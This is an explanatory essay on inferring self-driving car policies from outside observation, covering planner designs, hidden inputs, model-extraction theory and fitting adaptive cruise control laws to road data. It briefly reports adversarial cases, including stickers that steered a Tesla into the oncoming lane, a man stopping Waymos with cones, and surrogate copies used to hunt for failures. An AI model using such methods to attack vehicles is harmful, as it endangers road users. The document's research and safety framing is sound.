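# Reverse-engineering a self-driving car's policy from its observed behaviour, and the effort it takes

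## What a driving policy is and what an outsider can see of it

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck whose software steers, accelerates and brakes for some or all of a journey. Its *driving policy* is the mapping from what the vehicle perceives and remembers to what it does next. Companies keep the details as trade secrets, but anyone nearby can watch how the vehicle behaves on a public road. Reverse-engineering a driving policy means inferring its rules from that behaviour. Competitors, safety researchers, accident investigators and attackers all have reasons to try, and their aims range from finding one response they can rely on to building a full working copy. How far they get depends on the design of the software and on how much of its input an outsider can observe.

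### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning works out a safe and comfortable path for the car, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Another module locates the car on a stored map.

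The *planner* chooses the manoeuvre and the path. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides it into route planning (which streets to take), behaviour planning (whether to follow, change lane or yield) and trajectory planning (where the car should be at each moment of the next few seconds). Route planning hardly reacts to the surrounding traffic, so most of what another road user would call the car's driving style comes from the other two layers.

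In symbols, a policy is a function π that takes a state *s* and returns an action *a*:

*a* = π(*s*)

The action is the next bit of steering, braking or acceleration, plus any signal. The state *s* is everything the choice depends on, including current sensor data, memory, map, route, and any messages the car receives. If the planner has a random element, the policy π returns a probability for each action instead of a single action. An outsider never records *s*, only *o*, the part of the scene visible from the kerb. Most of the difficulty of reverse-engineering the policy comes from the difference between *o* and *s*.

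A toy planner with three rules makes this concrete.

- **Following.** It keeps a time gap of *T* = 2 seconds behind the car in front, which is 20 metres at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and 30 metres at 15.
- **Merging.** When a car in the next lane signals to move in ahead, it makes room if the gap in front is more than *G* = 20 metres. Otherwise it carries on as before.
- **Passing.** Behind a stationary obstacle it waits *W* = 8 seconds and then drives round, provided the next lane is clear.

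The car's state consists of its speed, the gap ahead, the neighbour's turn signal, whether there is an obstacle, whether the next lane is clear, and a timer that starts when the car stops. An outsider can see everything except the timer. Anyone who knows the form of the rules and the three numbers *T*, *G* and *W* knows the whole policy.

### Rules, optimisation and neural networks

The toy planner is *rule-based*, meaning engineers wrote down what to do in each case. The weakness of this approach is the number of cases. Nebot and Berrio Perez call the range of possible driving scenarios effectively unbounded, and engineers can spend years adding special rules for rare ones.

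A planner built on *optimisation* computes its path afresh many times a second by looking for the cheapest one. In the standard form that Hu and colleagues give, the planner picks controls *u*₁, *u*₂, … to minimise

Σ *J*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ) + *J*_N(*x*_N), subject to *x*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the vehicle's position and motion at step *i*, *f* describes how the vehicle responds to its controls, *N* is the last step the planner considers, and *J* is the cost. Further constraints cap speed and steering and keep every *x*ᵢ out of the space where a collision would occur. The main secret in such a planner is the cost function, which sets how heavily harsh braking counts against a second of delay. The same cost function can produce quite different manoeuvres in different traffic, so a list of manoeuvres describes it poorly.

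A *neural* planner's behaviour is determined by numerical weights set by training, rather than by hand-written cases or an explicit list of costs for each manoeuvre. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two common training stages. In imitation learning, the network learns to predict what human drivers did, which gives it natural lane positions and ordinary courtesy when merging. Reinforcement learning then rewards safety margins and smoothness, with the emphasis on rare and dangerous situations. A decent model of a good human driver therefore gives an outsider a fair first guess at the policy in everyday traffic, and whatever is peculiar to one company's car probably shows up in rare situations.

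Self-driving vehicles on the road in 2025 and 2026 rely heavily on neural planners, usually combined with more explicit components. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network running from camera input to vehicle control. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* makes a good case that Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, is closer to Tesla's approach than its reputation for the older style suggests. Waymo, Tesla and the British firm Wayve all train their networks "end to end", using errors in the final driving decision to adjust every earlier part. Their systems differ more in how many parts they have. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a fast component that fuses the sensor data, a slower vision-language model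 for odd scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a decoder that generates the path. A separate layer then checks each proposed path, and according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) it does so against physical limits and traffic law.

The companies disagree publicly about these designs. Waymo's head of onboard software warns of the risks of single end-to-end systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), while Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, defends them in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, arguing that they can learn subtle value judgments. Many of these systems are composites, which makes their behaviour harder for an outsider to interpret. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) presents a research version in which explicit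 traffic rules restrict the commands of a trained network without changing the network itself. An engineer with the logs can tell which rule intervened, but a bystander who sees the car brake can't tell whether the network or a rule caused it.

*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026) describes a clearer example, from a production driving computer that runs a modular neural planner and an end-to-end planner side by side. In one recorded scene, the modular planner's path continued straight while the end-to-end planner's path slowed and turned right. The car can follow only one path at a time, so an outsider would never learn that the other path existed.

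### What shows and what stays hidden

A bystander with a video camera can measure the car's position and speed, see when it brakes, and note its turn signals and hazard lights. These are outputs, and the inputs are much harder to observe.

An outsider can see a parked van but not the software's perception of it, such as whether it has detected the van or classified it as parked rather than briefly stopped. The software's memory is also hidden. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, third-party notes on an October 2025 talk by Elluswamy, lists the inputs to Tesla's network as 30 seconds of video from seven cameras, sound, motion data at 100 readings a second, and the map and route for the next few miles. From these inputs, about two billion tokens (small chunks of data), the network computes two tokens, the next steering and the next acceleration. An outsider can estimate those two outputs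 rather well. Waymo's network also takes in the vehicle's own history, according to Tsui's (2026) slides in *ML at Waymo*.

A car may slow for something that is on its map but that nobody at the scene can see. Waymo describes its detailed maps as a "mental memory" that serves as another input alongside the sensors. Tesla long dismissed that approach, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD*, reports that it is now building maps too, partly to fix errors with speed limits and parking. Outsiders also cannot see the car's planned route. A car that stays behind a slow lorry may be doing so because it has a turn coming up. If a planner draws candidate paths at random, even a perfect record of the state would not determine the car's action.

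An outsider also cannot tell from looking at a car when its software has changed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two recalls in November 2026 that appear to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. A software update had already fixed one of the faults before the company filed the notice. Someone who had spent the autumn recording that behaviour would have had an accurate description of a policy no longer in use.

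Remote staff can also affect what the car does. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, drew on letters to seven US companies and found that all of them use remote staff and refused to disclose how often those staff step in. The staff mostly answer questions or approve a course of action, although Tesla's can drive the car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at a time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each agent helps one car at a time, at most about one car in 43 can be getting help at any moment. Even this small share matters, because cars request help in confusing scenes, which are the scenes an investigator is most likely to care about.

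A self-driving car's behaviour can depend heavily on a variable that an outside observer can't see, such as a remote agent's answer to a question. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an example from Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by, and an agent in Michigan replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended.

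If the agent had answered "Yes", the car would presumably have stayed where it was, even with the same street, bus and other traffic. An onlooker who knew nothing of the exchange could reasonably have concluded that the car stops for school buses and then passes after a fixed wait, as the toy planner does with obstacles, or that it goes once enough other drivers have gone. Both rules fit what the onlooker could see, but they miss that the car passed because of the agent's answer.

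The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 produced the same confusion across the city. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But some cars first asked remote staff for confirmation, and they waited as the requests piled up. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that people in the street filmed cars standing in the road with their hazard lights flashing. Those people could not see the backlog of requests, which helped determine which cars moved.

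Some hidden variables are easier to recover than others. The toy planner's timer is invisible in a photograph, but an observer can recover it fully from a recording that begins when the car stops. The route becomes visible when the car turns. An agent's one-word answer can't be seen in the scene, and the Austin exchange became public only because investigators had the means to find out about it.

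### Forms of access

People outside the company differ in how much access they have. The table runs roughly from least access to most, and each step up tends to take more effort.

| Position | What this person can observe | What this person can arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Motion and lights, usually for a few seconds | Nothing, while only watching |
| Other driver | The same, for as long as the two cars share a road | Gaps, merges and stops near the car |
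| Passenger | The route, and whatever the cabin screen displays | The destination |
| Owner | The same on every trip, and the software version | Time, place, settings and repeat runs |
| Holder of a simulator that runs the real planner | Exact inputs and outputs | Any scene, any number of times |
| Holder of the code and weights | The internal calculations as well | Changes to the software itself |

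The table's order is not strict, since a passenger observes more than another driver does but can arrange less. Security research usually starts further down the table than a bystander can. In that field, a *black box* is a system whose inputs and outputs an outsider can observe but whose code and weights are hidden. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys attacks on vehicle cameras and other sensors. In the most restrictive setting it describes, the attacker gets only the model's final output. Even that attacker normally chooses the input. A person on the pavement sees the output but only part of the input, so they can observe less of a car in traffic than the definition of a black box assumes.

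The right-hand column of the table separates *passive observation*, which means recording the car in traffic that the observer did not arrange, from a *probe*, which is one traffic situation staged to see how the car responds. The toy planner shows why the difference matters. It makes room for a merging car when the gap ahead is more than 20 metres. In steady following its gap is always two seconds' worth of road, so the gap is more than 20 metres exactly when the speed is more than 10 metres per second (36 km/h). If a bystander recorded a thousand merges in steady traffic, a rule about speed would fit every one of them as well as the true rule about distance. A single probe could distinguish the two rules. The car in front draws ahead while the toy planner is still slow, so that the gap is long, and another car signals to merge. Passive observation could also settle the matter, but the observer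 would have to wait until traffic happened to produce that combination.

### What access to the software adds

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) suggests that the puzzle remains even at the bottom of the table. The lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, used a flaw that Tesla has since fixed to get full administrator rights on the Autopilot computer of a Tesla Model S running 2018 software. Its researchers took the program files apart and watched the software as it ran. They traced camera images through preprocessing into one large network that handled most visual tasks, and from there to a controller that located the car on an internal map and issued driving commands.

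Even so, they did not examine the internals of much of the system. Tesla had converted the network's arithmetic to a compact form and compiled some of its layers privately, so the researchers treated the network as a black box, feeding in images and recording the results. Each trial took at least a second, which ruled out the slower methods, including training a substitute network. They also treated the controller, the part closest to a planner, as a black box. They didn't need to understand it for their purpose, because the car's path would change if they could influence what the cameras reported.

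The researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab found one weakness. Small stickers on the road led the test car, in its automatic steering mode, into the lane for oncoming traffic, because the steering relied on the lane the cameras had identified, with no check on whether that lane ran the wrong way. The researchers also tried to make a real lane marking disappear from the car's view without anyone noticing, but failed, and they judged lane recognition to be robust in ordinary conditions. Carrying out the sticker test did not require breaking into the car, as the lab stresses, but it is harder to say whether anyone would have thought of the test without first reading the software.

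Tesla's 2018 controller still contained a lot of code for strategic choices, which an analyst could in principle have read line by line. Tesla has since replaced most of that code with a neural network. Someone who stole the weights today would have an exact copy of the network but would still have to run it through traffic situations to find out when it lets another car in.

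## What it means to have recovered a policy

"Recovering the policy" could mean anything from measuring one fact about it, such as the toy planner's eight-second wait behind an obstacle, to building a complete working replacement. The five definitions below run roughly from hardest to easiest. In them, π is the car's real policy and π̂ is the outsider's reconstruction of it.

- The same action in every state: π̂(*s*) = π(*s*) for every state *s*, including states that no car has met yet.
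- A high-fidelity copy in ordinary traffic: in a state drawn at random from everyday driving, π̂(*s*) is very likely to be within a small tolerance of π(*s*). *Fidelity* means how closely a copy's actions match the original's, mistakes included.
- The parameters or rules of an assumed form: the outsider assumes that π belongs to a known family of policies and works out which member it is. For the toy planner, that means finding *T*, *G* and *W*.
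- The objective: the outsider finds the cost function that the planner minimises, apart from changes that never affect a choice, such as doubling every cost.
- One regularity: the outsider finds a condition under which the car nearly always responds in the same way, such as stopping for a certain object, without knowing the rest of the policy.

The order of the middle three can change. An observer who correctly guessed the form of the toy planner's rules could find its three numbers much faster than they could train a network to imitate the planner, and would end up with almost the same action in every state. If the guess was wrong, the numbers might be of very little use.

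None of these goals requires the network's weights. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls exact recovery of the weights a strawman, because many sets of weights produce identical behaviour. In a common type of network, for example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

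### What each goal is worth

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the attacker wants a model to use, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants to study a model before attacking it. A competitor is interested in theft because it wants a car that drives well. It has no use for the original's mistakes, and a copy that drove well in ordinary traffic could save some of the cost of collecting data and training. Recovering the objective might be worth more, since a company could apply the same priorities to a lorry with different brakes.

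A saboteur wants a copy that reproduces the original planner's mistakes. With a faithful copy, they could look for inputs that make it fail and then try those inputs on the real car. The copy would be a *surrogate*, a model that an attacker or tester uses in place of the real planner. The plan depends on *transfer*, the degree to which attacks that work on one planner also work on another. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes high-fidelity copies as highly valuable for later attacks. But fidelity in ordinary traffic may be the wrong measure for a saboteur, who needs the copy to match the original on deliberately altered inputs.

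A prankster may need to know only one regularity in a self-driving car's behaviour. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who kept stopping Waymo cars by relying on their response to traffic cones. He didn't need to know how the cars merge or choose a route.

Safety researchers might want any of the five, but a partial description is often enough for them. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) defines a driving policy's "behavioral fingerprint" as the list of its actions in a fixed set of test states:

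*f* = (π(*s*₁), π(*s*₂), …, π(*s*_M))

Here *M* is the number of test states, which include both typical driving and dangerous borderline cases. Each action consists of an acceleration and a steering command. The fingerprint tracks how a policy shifts during training. An outsider could stage a similar set of scenes before and after a software update, and would learn whether the car's behaviour had changed in those scenes, but not whether it had changed in others.

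### Accuracy and fidelity

Researchers developed most of these ideas for classifiers, which sort inputs such as pictures into categories. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes attacks that extract reinforcement-learning policies as still limited. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, give a formal definition of success for such policies. It compares the original and the copy over a sequence of *n* states, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and sets a separate tolerance for each of two differences:

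|E[Σ *r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)] − E[Σ *r*(*s*ᵢ, *â*ᵢ)]| ≤ δ

E[*d*({*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ}, {*â*₁, …, *â*ₙ})] ≤ ξ

In state *s*ᵢ the original takes action *a*ᵢ and the copy takes *â*ᵢ. The reward *r* is a score for taking an action in a state. A driving reward might give points for progress and deduct them for harsh braking. Σ adds up the scores over the sequence, E averages over any randomness, and the vertical bars give the absolute difference between the two totals. The first line defines accuracy by requiring the copy's expected total score to be within δ of the original's. The second line defines fidelity by requiring *d*, a distance between the two policies' action probabilities, to stay within the tolerance ξ. For *d*, Chen and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

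Suppose a car brakes unnecessarily whenever it reaches the shadow of a bridge. A copy that also brakes for shadows would pass on both accuracy and fidelity. A copy that ignores them would drive slightly better than the original, so it could pass on accuracy but fail on fidelity. Chen and colleagues describe accuracy as matching or exceeding the original, but their formula would also reject a copy that did much better. Papers also use these terms differently. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* uses "extraction accuracy" for how well a copy reproduces the target's predictions, which is close to what others call fidelity.

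A copy that matches the original in 999 states but fails to brake in the next would still score very well on an average over the whole drive. The definition covers every sequence of states, including unusual ones, but an experimenter can check only the sequences they have run. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, copies earned as much reward as the original in the normal environment but missed behaviour that the owner had planted in unusual states.

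Many different copies can also have high fidelity. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) extracted copies of several classifiers, including one that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. They made thousands of versions of each copy by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units. On the census tasks, fidelity stayed above 0.91 with one extraction method and mostly above 0.85 with the other, but between 20% and 100% of people, depending on the task and settings, received conflicting predictions from different versions.

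The 100% figure sounds worse than it is, because it counts a person if even one of the 5,000 versions disagrees. On the income task, the most divergent of the least altered versions disagreed with the reference copy on about 8% to 10% of people, which is still a lot for models with nearly the same fidelity. A planner's inputs vary far more than the answers on a census form, so there is no obvious reason to expect copies of a planner to disagree less.

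### Two planners and one dead traffic light

Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, set a much stricter standard:

max over *s* ∈ *S* of ‖π_θ̂(*s*) − π_θ\*(*s*)‖₂ ≤ ψ

*S* is the set of all possible states. The real policy is a network with weights θ\*, and θ̂ is the attacker's estimate of those weights. The double bars with a subscript 2 give the straight-line distance between two actions, and "max" takes the largest such distance over all states. The attacker chooses the tolerance ψ, a positive number. The copy's action must be within ψ of the original's in every state, however rare, which makes this a *uniform* bound.

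Sajid and colleagues state that an attacker can't guarantee this bound from observations alone. They don't write out the argument, but it can be made with two hypothetical planners, A and B, that follow the toy planner's three rules and behave identically at working traffic lights. At a dead light, A treats the junction as a four-way stop and moves off at 1.5 metres per second squared when its turn comes, while B stays where it is. An outsider records one of them for a year in a city with no power cuts, and wants a copy accurate to within ψ = 0.5.

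The recordings would be the same for A and B, so the outsider's method would produce the same copy for both. At the dead light, the copy's acceleration has to be between 1.0 and 2.0 to be close enough to A, and between −0.5 and 0.5 to be close enough to B. No number is in both ranges, so the method must fail for at least one planner. The same argument works for any two planners that agree on everything observed and differ by more than 2ψ somewhere else.

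Recording a self-driving car for longer helps predict what it will do at a dead traffic light only if the recordings include one. Recordings from an ordinary month before the San Francisco power cut would have shown little about how Waymo's fleet would cope with it.

*Identifiability* is whether enough observations of the available kind could single out one answer. If they couldn't, collecting more of them won't help. A and B are identifiable to anyone who can watch them at dead traffic lights. The toy planner's merging rule isn't identifiable from steady traffic, because the distance rule and the speed rule always agree there.

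Even an outsider who could stage any scene could miss behaviour that depends on the car's memory of earlier events. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, study machines that respond to a series of inputs and have finitely many internal states. If the longest test has *N* inputs, a machine could pass every test and still behave differently from input *N* + 1 onwards. Edward Moore proved a general result of this kind in 1956. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, explains that experiments can set a lower limit on the number of internal states but never an upper one. An observer can discover that a car has a rule for school buses, but can't establish by observation alone that it has no other rules.

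Recovering a policy can take a very large number of queries even when the investigator can choose any input. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks whose output is zero except on a tiny part of the input space. If that part depends on *k* inputs with *p* possible values each, finding it can take about *pᵏ* queries. With four pixels and 256 brightness levels, that is about 4.3 billion. Even when the weights of two networks are known, no known method can quickly check in every case that the networks always agree. These are worst cases built for a proof, and trained driving networks may be much easier.

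### Assumptions that would rescue the inference

It helps to assume that the policy is smooth, meaning that similar situations lead to similar actions. Suppose a planner's acceleration changes by at most 0.1 metres per second squared for each metre of gap, and an outsider has recorded the acceleration at gaps of 10, 20, 30 metres and so on. Any gap in that range is within 5 metres of a recorded one, so using the nearest recorded action gives an error of at most 0.5 metres per second squared. *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* (2017) proves more generally that the worst error shrinks to a small fixed margin if the observations become dense throughout the region of interest. The outsider would still have to cover that region, and would need a measure of similarity that separates situations such as a dead traffic light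 and a lit one, which differ by only a few pixels but call for very different responses.

Driving policies also change abruptly. The toy planner ignores a merging car when the gap is 19.9 metres and makes room when it is 20.1. *Instabilities of Robot Motion* gives a geometric reason why some planners must have such jumps. Suppose a robot is on an island with a lake in the middle, and its destination moves once around the lake while its starting point stays fixed. If the planned path changed smoothly throughout, it would end up with an extra loop around the lake. But the destination is back where it began, so the planner should return the original path. At some point on the way round, a tiny change of destination must therefore produce a completely different path.

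*Topological complexity of motion planning* states the general theorem that a planner handling every start and destination can be continuous only if the space of positions can shrink to a point within itself, which a space with a lake in it can't do. The theorem applies only loosely to a car passing a parked van, since the car could always pass on the same side. Yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to let someone merge, cause jumps in driving behaviour more directly.

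Knowing the form of the rules helps more. If the outsider knows that the planner has the toy planner's three rules and no special rule for dead lights, a year of traffic is plenty of data. Even then, they may not meet the uniform bound. Suppose the car carried on at a gap of 19 metres and made room at 21. *G* is somewhere between, and a copy with *G* = 20 could do the wrong thing at 20.2. Observing more merges would narrow the range but not determine *G* exactly, unless the outsider also knew that the engineers had picked a round number. An error in such a narrow range would hardly matter to a competitor, which suggests that the uniform bound is stricter than most people need.

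When a planner has memory, testers often assume a limit on its number of internal states. The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of states the limit allows beyond those in the tester's description. Vaandrager and Melse consider a small limit unrealistic for a black box, because adding one yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. They assume instead that every hidden state is within a few inputs of a situation the tester already knows how to reach. That assumption might suit a car that behaves oddly just after a hard stop, but not one that reacts to something that happened an hour ago.

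Sajid and colleagues assume the attacker has an approximate version of the total reward that training maximised, with a known limit on its error. The attacker uses this to list all the policies at which training could have stopped, then discards any whose actions differ from the observed ones by more than ψ. Under their assumptions, at least one surviving candidate meets the uniform bound, but the attacker may not know which. In one test, a surviving candidate stayed within ψ along the observed path but exceeded it elsewhere, much as a copy of planner A would if the real car used planner B.

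The proof assumes that training ended at a peak of the objective and that the policy has no memory beyond the current state. For a network like Tesla's, that state would have to include 30 seconds of video. The attacker would also have to learn the objective, and driving behaviour alone is often consistent with several objectives.

### Predicting a move and finding a failure

Drivers predict each other's next moves all the time without knowing the rules behind them. In steady traffic, even the mistaken speed rule predicts the toy planner's merges well enough. The aim of reverse-engineering is a description that still works when conditions change.

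Finding a failure takes only one state in which the car does something unacceptable. Tencent's researchers found such a state with their road stickers while treating Tesla's controller as a black box. Even with a perfect copy of the policy, someone would still have to decide what counts as unacceptable and search for the states that produce it. A regularity in a car's behaviour needn't be a failure either. In Denver, the cars stopped because Waymo had programmed them to treat the objects around them as marking a no-go zone.

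## Recovering parameters and rules when the form of the planner is known

Outsiders have reverse-engineered adaptive cruise control from its behaviour more often than any other commercial driving system. It holds a car at a chosen speed, or a chosen distance behind a slower car, while the driver steers and supervises. Manufacturers generally neither patent nor disclose the details, as Goodall and Lan (2020) note in *Car-following Characteristics of Adaptive Cruise Control from Empirical Data*. But engineers know roughly what form the rule takes, so an outsider only has to measure a few numbers. The same approach works for rules that switch at a threshold, and for software that moves through a small set of modes, such as the stages of a lane change. How well it works depends mostly on whether the assumed form is right.

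### The constant time-gap law

Most studies of adaptive cruise control assume some version of this law:

*a* = *k*₁(*s* − *s*₀ − *τv*) + *k*₂(*v*_L − *v*)

The car's acceleration is *a*, its speed is *v*, and the speed of the car ahead is *v*_L. The letter *s* now stands for the gap between the two cars rather than for the whole state. The car would leave a gap of *s*₀ at a standstill, and *τ* is its time gap, so the system aims for a gap of *s*₀ + *τv*. The gain *k*₁ sets how strongly the car corrects errors in the gap, and *k*₂ sets how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed between the two cars. The toy planner's following rule has the same kind of target, with *s*₀ = 0 and *τ* = 2, but doesn't specify how the car returns to it after a disturbance.

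Suppose an observer records a steady gap of 34 metres at 20 metres per second, and 49 metres at 30. In steady driving the acceleration is zero and the two speeds are equal, so the gap must be exactly *s*₀ + *τv*:

34 = *s*₀ + 20*τ*

49 = *s*₀ + 30*τ*

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 15 = 10*τ*, so *τ* is 1.5 seconds and *s*₀ is 4 metres. The observer has learned nothing about *k*₁ and *k*₂, because both multiply zero and any positive gains would produce the same two gaps.

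The gains can be estimated when the car ahead changes speed. If it slows abruptly from 20 to 18 metres per second, the gap has not yet changed, so the first term is still zero and *a* = −2*k*₂. Braking at 0.4 metres per second squared would then mean *k*₂ is 0.2. A little later, the speeds may match again while the gap is still 5 metres too short. The second term is then zero and *a* = −5*k*₁, so braking at 0.25 metres per second squared would mean *k*₁ is 0.05. On a real road, both terms are active at once and the measurements are noisy, so researchers fit all the parameters together to several minutes of driving.

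### Why the inputs have to vary

Wang, Gunter and colleagues, in *Online parameter estimation methods for adaptive cruise control systems*, show that fitting to steady driving can produce badly wrong parameters. They simulated 15 minutes of driving behind a car at a constant 24 metres per second, with *k*₁ = 0.08, *k*₂ = 0.12 and *τ* = 1.5. Their version of the law leaves out *s*₀. A standard fitting method recovered the time gap correctly but put *k*₁ at 8.34 and *k*₂ at 7.30, about 100 and 60 times too high. The fitted model still reproduced the simulated gaps with an error of zero to two decimal places. When the researchers replaced the constant speed with a recording of a human driver on a highway, the same method recovered all three parameters.

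The fit to the steady recording alone would not have revealed that two of the three numbers were wrong. The same problem arises with the toy planner's merging rule in steady traffic.

The method in that test was batch optimisation. It guesses the numbers, simulates a car following the recorded lead car, compares the simulated gaps with the recorded ones and adjusts the guess. Least squares is faster because it needs no simulation. It rewrites the law so that the speed one time step later is a weighted sum of three measurements:

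*v*_next = *γ*₁*v* + *γ*₂*s* + *γ*₃*v*_L

The weights are *γ*₁ = 1 − (*k*₁*τ* + *k*₂)Δ*t*, *γ*₂ = *k*₁Δ*t* and *γ*₃ = *k*₂Δ*t*, where Δ*t* is the time step, usually a tenth of a second. Ordinary regression estimates the three weights, and solving these equations then gives the gains and the time gap. In steady driving the three measurements stay in fixed proportion, so many sets of weights fit equally well.

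A third approach is to use a particle filter, which runs a few hundred candidate sets of parameter values through the recording and gives more weight to those that predict the next measurement well.

Wang and colleagues ran all three methods on data from a 15-minute drive by a 2019 SUV on a freeway in Nashville. They read the data from the SUV's own radar over its internal network, which an owner could do without putting equipment on the car ahead.

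| Method | *k*₁ | *k*₂ | *τ* (seconds) | Average gap error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch optimisation | 0.023 | 0.194 | 1.23 | 2.0 m | 12.0 s |
| Least squares, updated at each step | 0.017 | 0.164 | 1.13 | 2.2 m | 0.06 s |
| Particle filter | 0.043 | 0.164 | 1.22 | 2.6 m | 8.7 s |

The gap errors are similar, at about 5% to 6.5% of the gap, and the estimates of the time gap agree to within about a tenth of a second. But for the same car on the same drive, the highest estimate of *k*₁ is two and a half times the lowest.

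The estimates varied far more for a 2019 Hyundai Nexo on an Italian motorway. *The Unscented Kalman Filter for Nonlinear Parameter Identification* (Ampountolas, 2023) used a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate and corrects it with each new measurement. The filter put *k*₁ between 0.15 and 0.21, depending on its starting point, while three versions of least squares put it between 0.004 and 0.013. One of those versions gave a negative *k*₂, which would mean the car speeds up when the car ahead slows down. The time-gap estimates were again close together, from 1.12 to 1.29 seconds.

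Ampountolas prefers the Kalman filter because its average gap error was 12 to 14 centimetres, against more than 2 metres for least squares. But the filter corrects itself against the measured gap ten times a second, so its small error is weak evidence that the fitted law could follow another car on its own. Ampountolas also derives a mathematical condition for recovering all three numbers. It requires the lead car's speed to vary at enough different frequencies, so some variation alone may not meet it.

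### Fits to cars on sale

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. An earlier paper, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), fitted a similar law to one 2015 luxury electric car.

In the larger study, a lead car drove set speed profiles while the test car followed on cruise control. Some profiles held each speed for a minute to reveal the target gap. Others alternated between two speeds 6 or 10 miles per hour apart, or dipped by up to 20 miles per hour for five seconds, to reveal the gains. GPS receivers on both cars measured the gap. The researchers added a delay to the law to account for sensor lag, and fitted five parameters to each car at its shortest and longest gap settings.

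They used only the first half of the 6-mile-per-hour oscillations for fitting and kept everything else for testing. On the test data, the typical speed error ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 metres per second, and the gap error from 1.1 to 9.5 metres. The fitted time gaps ranged from 0.54 to 2.05 seconds, and *k*₁ from 0.012 to 0.071. Given how much *k*₁ can vary with the fitting method, differences in *k*₁ between brands may not mean much.

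Some of the other numbers look doubtful too. The researchers capped the delay at one second, and three of the fourteen fits were within a hundredth of a second of that cap, which suggests a higher cap would have produced longer delays. The standstill gap is partly hypothetical for four of the seven models, because their cruise control switches off below 25 miles per hour.

The fitted laws predicted that all seven models were "string unstable", meaning that a small slowdown grows as it passes back through a line of identical cars. To test this, Gunter and colleagues put seven cars of one model behind a lead car that slowed from 50 miles per hour to 44. The fitted law predicted that the last car would slow to about 33 miles per hour, but it dropped below 25 and its cruise control returned control to the driver. The law correctly predicted that the slowdown would grow but underestimated by how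 much, since a small error in modelling one car can grow along the line.

Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) published a broader set of recordings from Europe in *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments*. It covers 16 vehicles, 11 of them with adaptive cruise control. The first version contains about 24 hours and nearly 2,000 kilometres of driving from three campaigns. Two took place on motorways in northern Italy, where other drivers cut in, toll booths split up the line of cars and tunnels degraded the GPS signal. The third used more precise equipment on a Swedish test track, with a line of five cars that included a Tesla Model 3 and a BMW X5.

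The database later grew to 22 vehicles, according to Raju, Schakel and colleagues (2022) in *Car-Following Properties of a Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control System*. People who had no part in the driving still use it. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) uses it to compare electric cars with combustion cars, partly because the earlier American recordings cover a narrow range of speeds and include no fully electric cars.

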